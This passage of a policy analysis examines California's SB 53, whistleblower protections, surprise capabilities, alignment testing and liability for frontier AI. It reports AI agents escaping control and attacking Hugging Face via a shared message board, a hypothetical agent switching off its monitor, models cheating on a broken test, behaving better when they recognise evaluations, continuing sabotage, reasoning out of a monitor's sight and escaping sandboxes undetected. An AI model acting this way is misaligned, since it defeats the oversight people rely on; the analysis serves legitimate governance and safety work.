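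The European code might have produced a different result because it lists access to additional tools among the events that can call for an updated model report. If the code covered the model, the February decision could have prompted an update, though the company would still have decided whether the change was material.

Kwon and Casper describe several possible remedies without endorsing any:

- Duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would catch the February decision, but officials would have to trust the company's account of it.
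- Duties could begin once the company has used a set amount of computing power to run the model. That is easier to verify, but it may not track the danger.
- Companies could keep continuous records of changes and tests for inspectors to examine, if the state had inspectors who understood them.
- Penalties could rise with revenue, or the state could block a company's releases until its internal use complied with the rules.

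### The case against wider duties

A full report on an unreleased model could reveal legitimate secrets to rivals, such as how its developer trains and tests models, and whoever holds such reports becomes a target for attackers. METR, which sees confidential material from several companies, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already protect comparable secrets, although this takes secure facilities and expert staff. This supports confidential reports to government more than it supports publication.

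Wider duties would also take time and money, and a broad definition of internal use could burden ordinary experiments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies save work on public reports by reusing their confidential quarterly ones, with sensitive parts removed. Maheshwari and colleagues propose one reporting standard for California, New York and the EU, and would generally limit it to the most capable or riskiest internal model. These ideas would reduce paperwork, but companies would still have to wait for test results, and that delay may matter more to a company racing its rivals.

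A more serious objection is that reporting duties can discourage testing. If a law applies only once a company has found a dangerous capability, the company has a reason not to look for one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns of this effect. SB 53 creates a milder version of the same incentive because its summaries cover only what a company chooses to assess.

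Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies based on their spending. The rules could cover, for example, any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Such a developer might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and which tests and precautions it had used. Between disclosures, it might also have to report big decisions that could greatly increase a model's capabilities or the risk of severe harm, whatever the company called those decisions.

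Ball's comparison with bank supervision fits a model that engineers retrain every week. Under the suggested rule, the company in the example would probably have had to report in February that the model could now start its own training runs. In March, it would have had to disclose that it had tested the model only once.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal could miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities spread, and that developers might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries, though they expect courts to recognize such attempts. They leave open how strict the rules should be, but they consider some meaningful transparency requirements "prudent and warranted". A light-touch advocate could therefore accept wider coverage of internal use without accepting a licensing system. SB 53 already works partly as they propose, since most of its duties depend on a company's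 revenue as well as computing power.

Regular reports still wouldn't stop a company from running weak tests and reporting good results. METR proposes that outsiders assess the risk periodically, whether or not a release is due. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described plans for such assessments, and METR carried out the first a few months later. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls for the whole industry to adopt the practice. The four companies that took part had no right to approve the industry-level report, which makes its findings more credible than a company's own summary. But they took part voluntarily, so any of them could decline next time.

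### What developers have adopted voluntarily

OpenAI has tightened its internal controls since the July incident. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes an alignment evaluation, introduced with the company's Astra model, that a model must undergo before broader internal deployment. This is close to the test for scheming that Apollo's report recommended 17 months earlier. OpenAI also began monitoring everything Astra does, including its written reasoning. It isolated its research systems more strongly and set clearer rules for when employees must escalate a concern.

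The evaluation comes before "broader" deployment, so a smaller group may use a model before it has passed. The evaluation also wouldn't have prevented the July attack, which happened during a test. The monitoring is more relevant to that attack, if it works, and METR has helped to check whether it does at two companies. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, also exposed new weaknesses.

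Such exercises help companies fix problems that might never appear in a quarterly summary, but SB 53 requires neither the exercises nor OpenAI's alignment evaluation. The evaluation would become binding only if OpenAI wrote it into its frontier AI framework.

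## What employees can report, and to whom

OpenAI's staff saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until August. For most of that time, only people inside the company could have warned anyone. The same is true of most problems with an unreleased model, so whistleblowers matter most before release.

An employee's report reduces risk only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. On June 27, information about the message board reached OpenAI's on-call staff, but they saw no need to stop the test run. A whistleblower law can help by protecting employees who report and by giving them another place to report when their employer doesn't respond.

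### Who has protection

SB 53 builds on a general California law that forbids employers to punish employees for reporting violations of the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that SB 53 makes a company's published safety promises legally binding, so any employee is now protected when reporting a broken promise. The same protection covers reports of misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and of critical safety incidents that the company should have reported but didn't.

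Only covered employees, those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, have protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI finds it unclear who that includes. The term could cover everyone who works on information security, or it might mean only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

Contractors have neither kind of protection, although companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. Early drafts of SB 53 covered them, but the San Francisco Public Press found that legislators narrowed the definition of who was covered between September 2 and 5, 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that companies worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He said that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly.

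| | Breach of SB 53 | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Anonymous channel inside a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected | Yes |
| Other employee | Protected | Not protected | Unclear |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected | No |

Even a covered employee is protected only when reporting a danger that is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be enough, since the threshold is more than 50. By comparison, the San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard.

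SB 53's enacted text, reproduced by FindLaw, protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose such a danger. This applies even if nobody has been hurt yet and the employee turns out to be wrong, contrary to the San Francisco Public Press's conclusion that the law doesn't protect people who speak up before harm occurs. But it is hard to estimate how many people would die in a failure that has never happened, and LawAI worries that employees who can't do so will keep quiet.

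### Two witnesses

Suppose two people working late see the overnight agent turn off its monitor. One is a self-employed contractor the company hired to test its agents, and the other is a staff engineer who maintains the servers. No one has been injured.

The engineer should first check the company's frontier AI framework. If it promises that agents will never run unmonitored, the company may have broken SB 53, and he can report this to a government agency or a manager whether or not he is a covered employee. If it makes no such promise, he could report that the company failed to disclose a critical safety incident. But the company has 15 days to disclose it, and lawyers could disagree about whether the episode counts as an incident. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, which helps him if the definitions turn out not to apply.

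His other option is to report the agent itself as a danger. To do this, he has to be a covered employee and have reason to think that an agent like this could contribute to catastrophic harm. A court might not agree that maintaining servers makes him a covered employee. If he meets both conditions, he can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

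The contractor saw the same thing. She can call the Attorney General, but California's whistleblower laws wouldn't stop the company from ending her contract for doing so. SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent disclosure doesn't help her either, since it applies only to covered employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. She might do better to tell the engineer and hope he reports it. She would be safer in New York, where the general whistleblower law protects contractors and covers dangers that break no law.

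### Where a report goes

Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. These rules could have helped in June, when the decision to let the test run continue was left to on-call staff.

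LawAI notes that companies can probably work out who wrote a report submitted through the channel, especially if few people have access to it, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. Employees may use the channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they meet the stricter standard of "reasonable cause". Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still lose their job.

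SB 53 lists where a covered employee can report a danger. Outside the company, the list includes any "federal authority", but SB 53 doesn't specify whether that covers members of Congress. The list leaves out journalists and the public, even when the danger is imminent. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports, although any employee can report a violation of the law to that office.

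LawAI doubts that the authorities can do much about the risks employees report. In its view, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. It adds that the state offices need specialist expertise to judge the reports they receive.

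The Attorney General has since shown that he can act under other laws. His office announced in late September that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53.

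According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, an insider could have helped a great deal by telling investigators which records to ask for. The suit came four months after the attack, so reporting to investigators is much better suited to changing how a company runs its tests than to stopping an agent that is already out of control.

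The Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries will give the public some information about how people use these channels.

### The cost of retaliation

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.002% of its yearly revenue. The maximum penalty for other violations of SB 53 is 100 times as large.

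A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more than the fine. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Damages for a loss of that size would be about 200 times the fine.

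It is less certain that a court would award damages to an employee who suffers retaliation. LawAI believes that the state's labour code entitles the employee to them. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or compensation, and whistleblower lawyers make the same complaint in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). Under SB 53, the law's remedies add to those in other state laws, which favours LawAI's reading, but a fired employee may have to pay lawyers to prove this in court. The court can make the company cover those fees if the employee wins.

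The rules of proof also favour the employee. Once an employee shows that a report probably contributed to the firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. In the meantime, a judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated can issue a temporary injunction, which could keep the employee in the job. The injunction stays in force during an appeal.

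### A shield against layoffs?

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, argues that these injunctions would become a "layoff shield". An employee who expects to lose their job could file a whistleblower claim and freeze the decision for months with hardly any evidence, because terms such as "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" are so vague that almost anything might qualify. The company would feel pressure to settle even a weak claim. The post also warns that the quarterly reports to directors will give plaintiffs' lawyers a written record of what the board knew, and that companies will respond with box-ticking instead of better safety.

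SB 53 limits the injunctions that employees can get against retaliation. An injunction can't stop a company from disciplining or firing someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. The employee also has to give the judge reason to believe that the company retaliated, so reporting a frightening model isn't enough without some link to the firing. California employees who report ordinary violations of the law can already seek injunctions, so this kind of lawsuit isn't entirely new for AI companies.

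The objection still has some force, since an employee who hears rumours of layoffs could make a report and later cite the timing as evidence of retaliation. The post proposes modest remedies, such as requiring initial evidence of a link between the report and the employer's action, speeding up appeals, and making people who bring clearly baseless claims pay legal costs. The first would mostly make explicit what SB 53 already implies. The last could deter honest employees, who can't be sure how a court will read the definitions. Clearer definitions would help both employers and employees, because vague ones might encourage opportunistic reports and also discourage cautious engineers with real concerns.

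### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025. The Senate referred it to its health, education, labor and pensions committee. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

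The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to meet a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. A person who wins a retaliation case could get their job back, with double back pay and other damages, and a company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement or compulsory private arbitration to block the claim. The bill would therefore protect the contractor who watched the overnight agent, and she could report to Congress.

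Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. It protects reports of a danger only where the company has failed to "appropriately respond", so an employer could defend itself by pointing to even a superficial response. It covers violations of federal law but not of state laws such as SB 53. Employees of outside testing organizations would probably have no protection against the AI company whose model they were testing. The bill also lacks a civil fine and the early injunctions that California allows. California employees would therefore benefit from having both laws.

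Sayidali and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the proposal was still waiting for a vote. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. This was the proposal's best chance of passing so far. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions.

### What employees said publicly in 2026

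In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, a weaker request than an immediate slowdown. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, and ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes both companies welcoming the idea. Signing therefore carried little risk, so the statement is weak evidence that employees would report something their employer wanted to hide.

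Jacob Coxon went further in September, when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two senior colleagues still at the company publicly backed some of his claims. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

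These warnings show legislators how worried the people closest to the technology are. They don't identify a particular model, test or broken promise that an official could investigate. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly protect people who go to the public.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules were.

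The public facts don't show who is right, or whether any of the three had made a report that SB 53 protects. Safety researchers like them probably count as covered employees. But SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include independent research groups, so an employee who takes a concern to one may have no protection, even if the group understands the problem better than a state office does.

### What no employee has noticed

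Whistleblowers can report only what somebody has seen. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, but according to the company's report, it learned from an alert inside its network. On either account, no employee recognized the attack while it was happening. Anthropic's January incident also went unnoticed for months. Stronger protection for employees and contractors wouldn't have led anyone to report either attack earlier. If a misaligned system hid its actions well, nobody would have anything to report.

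Employees can notice when monitoring is off. An engineer who knew that OpenAI's usual monitoring was off during the July tests could have reported it before anything escaped. SB 53 would have protected that report if OpenAI's framework had promised monitoring for such tests. Otherwise, the law would have protected it only if the engineer was a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the lack of monitoring posed a catastrophic danger.

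## Dangerous capabilities that appear suddenly, and tests that miss them

An employee can report a dangerous ability only after somebody finds it, and companies find most abilities by testing for them. Safety frameworks, release reports and certificates also depend on those tests. When an ability comes as a surprise, how badly these safeguards fail depends on why it was a surprise.

### Three kinds of surprise

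People call an ability sudden in three situations. A new model may have made a real jump and can do something its predecessor couldn't. Steady improvement may have reached a threshold, such as the point where a model finishes an attack instead of getting most of the way. Or a model may have had the ability for months without anyone testing for it.

| | Framework reviewed once a year | Report at release | Certificate |
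|---|---|---|---|
| Real jump between models | Goes out of date between reviews | Can catch the jump, but internal use may have begun long before | Describes the older model |
| Steady trend crossing a line | Works if the developer draws a definite line in advance | Works if the developer tests against that line | Works if the assessor tests each new model |
| Ability nobody tested for | Fails | Fails | Fails |

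An untested ability is the worst case for light-touch rules because all three documents summarize tests that somebody chose to run. A reader can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or nobody tested for it. A real jump in ability undermines the rules less than it might seem, as long as somebody runs a hard enough test before anyone relies on the new model.

### A jump in hacking ability

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the clearest recent jump. It was published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network on which models practise attacks. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started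 with a machine on the network but no login details, and had to recover the administrator's credentials for the research systems.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) report the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
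| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, an approach AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

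AISI gave several reasons why a real network might be harder to break into:

- The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked recent security patches.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
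- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the outer defences.

The router mistake matters a good deal for judging what a foreign hacker could do. It matters less for loss of control, since an agent that works for its developer may already be inside the network. However, AISI had told the models to attack, so the result shows what they can do when asked but not whether they would do it unasked.

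A pass-or-fail test can also make a jump in capability look more complete than it was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, using challenges at four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level. The improvement is very large, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve some of the challenges, and GPT-6 Astra still failed most of those above the easy level.

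OpenAI had detected the jump in its own tests. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and AISI later found that its own results supported the rating for both Astra models. Advocates of light-touch rules can fairly cite this as a case where a company's framework worked.

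But outside confirmation depended on the company's consent. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November. Two months earlier, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had left AISI out of a model's pre-release testing for the first time. AISI received a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. SB 53 allows a developer to include AISI in pre-release testing or leave it out.

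Yearly reviews are much too slow for changes like these. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, two models had completed an attack on its hardened network. A company that reviewed its framework in January would have been planning for models that could not complete either attack.

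### Trends that cross a line

The April result looks like a jump if one counts completed attacks, but more like a trend if one counts steps. The weakly defended range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. But Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Tracking the average number of steps would have given some warning.

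In 2022 and 2023, researchers disputed whether AI abilities appear suddenly. Some had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Others replied that much of the abruptness came from all-or-nothing scoring. When a task requires success at every step, a modest improvement in each skill can turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. For example, if an attack has 32 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about 3% of its attacks. At 99% per step, it completes about 72%.

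The dispute matters less now. If only a completed attack does serious harm, the all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, even if it hides gradual progress. Results such as Irregular's also show that the success rate can more than double from one model to the next, even on a set of challenges that the older model could partly solve.

Other abilities have risen more slowly. In biology, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says its results "differed only modestly" from those of Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on research tasks, and graders estimated how long the work would take to reproduce without the model. They estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of its higher biology threshold. But he can't tell what number would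 have crossed it, and he isn't convinced that this method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

A definite number doesn't always settle the matter either. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its internal measures didn't show AI doubling the pace of its development work over a sustained period. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI research inside Anthropic had accelerated by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also updated this threshold in August. A steady trend should be the easiest case for a published framework, but only if somebody other than the developer can tell when the model has crossed the threshold.

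### Abilities nobody has measured

Testers often miss an ability because they stop too early. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A lower limit would have made the model look less capable. AISI also expects that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results on Zero Energy.

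Tests can also miss what models do together. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made on a target. A test that starts every model from scratch wouldn't show this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July relied on a shared message board.

Developers may not know which abilities to look for. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company that trains a model to program better can therefore also make it better at hacking. The company will probably test for hacking, which is now a well-known risk, but the same process could produce an ability that no one thinks to test for.

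Finally, a test can't show the next jump in capability once the best models solve nearly all of it. RAND thinks that standard hacking puzzles may be close to this point, known as saturation. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. AISI needed five months to build a harder range, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. An accurate certificate based on last year's tests could still miss what the newest model can do. Ziosi, Singer and their co-authors conclude that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

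Testers sometimes find a danger by accident. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by writing and running code on an outside service to get into AISI's own testing systems. A security alert went off, and no harm followed. AISI had designed the test to measure skill and saw this behavior only because the set-up was broken.

### Whether a test can certify a misaligned model

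All of these failures concern ability. Misalignment is harder to test for, because the tester wants to know what a model will choose to do later. A model can't break into Zero Energy without the skill to do it, but a misaligned model could behave well for as long as it thinks someone is testing it.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and has a test that aligned models always pass. The test catches 95% of misaligned models that mistake it for real work. If a misaligned model would never recognize the test, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate to about 0.6%. But if it would recognize the test nine times in ten and behave well whenever it did, it would pass about 90% of the time. A pass should then lower the estimate only to about 9%, even though the certificate would look the same.

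These numbers are invented, but recent models do often recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a pre-release trial, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's own figure is lower because it uses a narrower measure. Its investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) cites these figures from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

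A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested only one artificial task, and calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up more widely, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

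Anthropic has drawn different conclusions about test awareness at different times. In October 2025 it withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so often recognized them as tests, and wrote that it did not trust the set to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). Later, in its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic described awareness of testing as significantly higher than before but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Mythos 5, it added that the awareness was "not always verbalized", so a tester who reads only what the model writes will miss some of it.

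In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to the incidents in which its models attacked real organizations during hacking tests. The company's alignment tests hadn't prepared it for this behavior, which emerged in tests that weren't meant to measure alignment.

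Anthropic doesn't treat a passed test as proof. Its August *Risk Report* also relies on experience with earlier models, a review of how the company trained the new ones, and safeguards meant to limit the damage if the new models are misaligned. The limits Anthropic lists for this argument include the possibilities that models recognize tests more often than it believes and that their abilities or inclinations change suddenly as they grow. This is a reasonable way to argue under uncertainty, but a state official would find it much harder to check than a test score.

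More realistic tests would help. When AISI built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models considered that they might be in a test much less often. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used such simulations on four models and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In later work using this method, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did. A bad result is informative even if the model suspected a test, because it misbehaved anyway, but a good result is much weaker evidence. Alignment tests are therefore better suited to blocking a certificate than to supporting one.

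A company that can't rely on tests can still monitor its model as it works, usually by having another AI system review the model's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the researchers' finding that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't check steps the model doesn't write down. In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of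 the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

That figure leaves out the 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs in which it refused to try, and the tested version had no safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

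### What the delay before wide access buys

Light-touch advocates can reply that a dangerous ability in a laboratory isn't yet a danger to the world. Most organizations adopt new technology slowly. Freely downloadable models also trail the best ones by months, which gives defenders time to prepare.

There is good evidence for the delay. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in its tests. A later AISI comparison found a narrower gap, but AISI warned that this didn't show whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Such jumps can widen the gap again. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, couldn't run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks built around flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest closed models succeeded in 20 on average.

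Defenders have also used the time. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to security firms so that they could repair important software, as Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Mythos*. In a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud systems and found a previously unknown mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that automated tools, which anyone can download, have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. For a time teenagers could bring down major websites, but defenders adopted these tools and became safer.

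All this is a strong answer to misuse, except for the point about slow adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan use that point to predict AI's effects on jobs, and they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization to adopt AI.

It is a much weaker answer to loss of control inside a laboratory. A new model runs first on the developer's own network, so the developer gets none of the months that everyone else has. Its engineers are also among the fastest adopters of AI. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in August 2026 Anthropic was internally using a model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it didn't intend to release. The gap between that model and the best open-weight model protected hospitals and banks, but it couldn't protect Anthropic from a model it was already running.

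An AI company that checks its own defences with its current model can also miss holes that the next model would find. If a company had used GPT-5.6 Sol to search a network like Zero Energy, the model would have found no complete way in, while its successor would have found one every time. The company could ask the new model to check the defences instead. This would probably work if the model is well aligned, but if it isn't, the check would show it where the holes are.

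Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes extra safeguards against misuse for Fable. Safeguards of that kind wouldn't have restrained the overnight agent. Its engineers could have gained time to prepare only by keeping the new model away from the company's real systems until they had tested it.

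## Whether liability deters harm on this scale

A court can award damages for harm that nobody thought to test for, so a developer that expects to pay for whatever harm its model causes has a reason to look for dangers that no official has listed. That incentive depends on victims being able to win their claims and the developer being able to pay.

### How a court decides who pays

Most American accident claims are for negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand. The owner has to pay, however careful they were. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way.

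His reason is that courts tend to ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. In an AI case, Weil expects it to ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have trained such a model at all. Ball's co-author Ketan Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Courts have held, for instance, that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had tried to excuse a model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

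Strict liability has obstacles of its own. A week after OpenAI's July announcement, Keith Porcaro argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that some risk from advanced AI remains whatever precautions a company takes, as with dynamite. But he concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this form of strict liability for activities that threaten injury or property damage, rather than stolen data. Ramakrishnan adds that a leading statement of the law excludes activities in common use, and powerful models are spreading.

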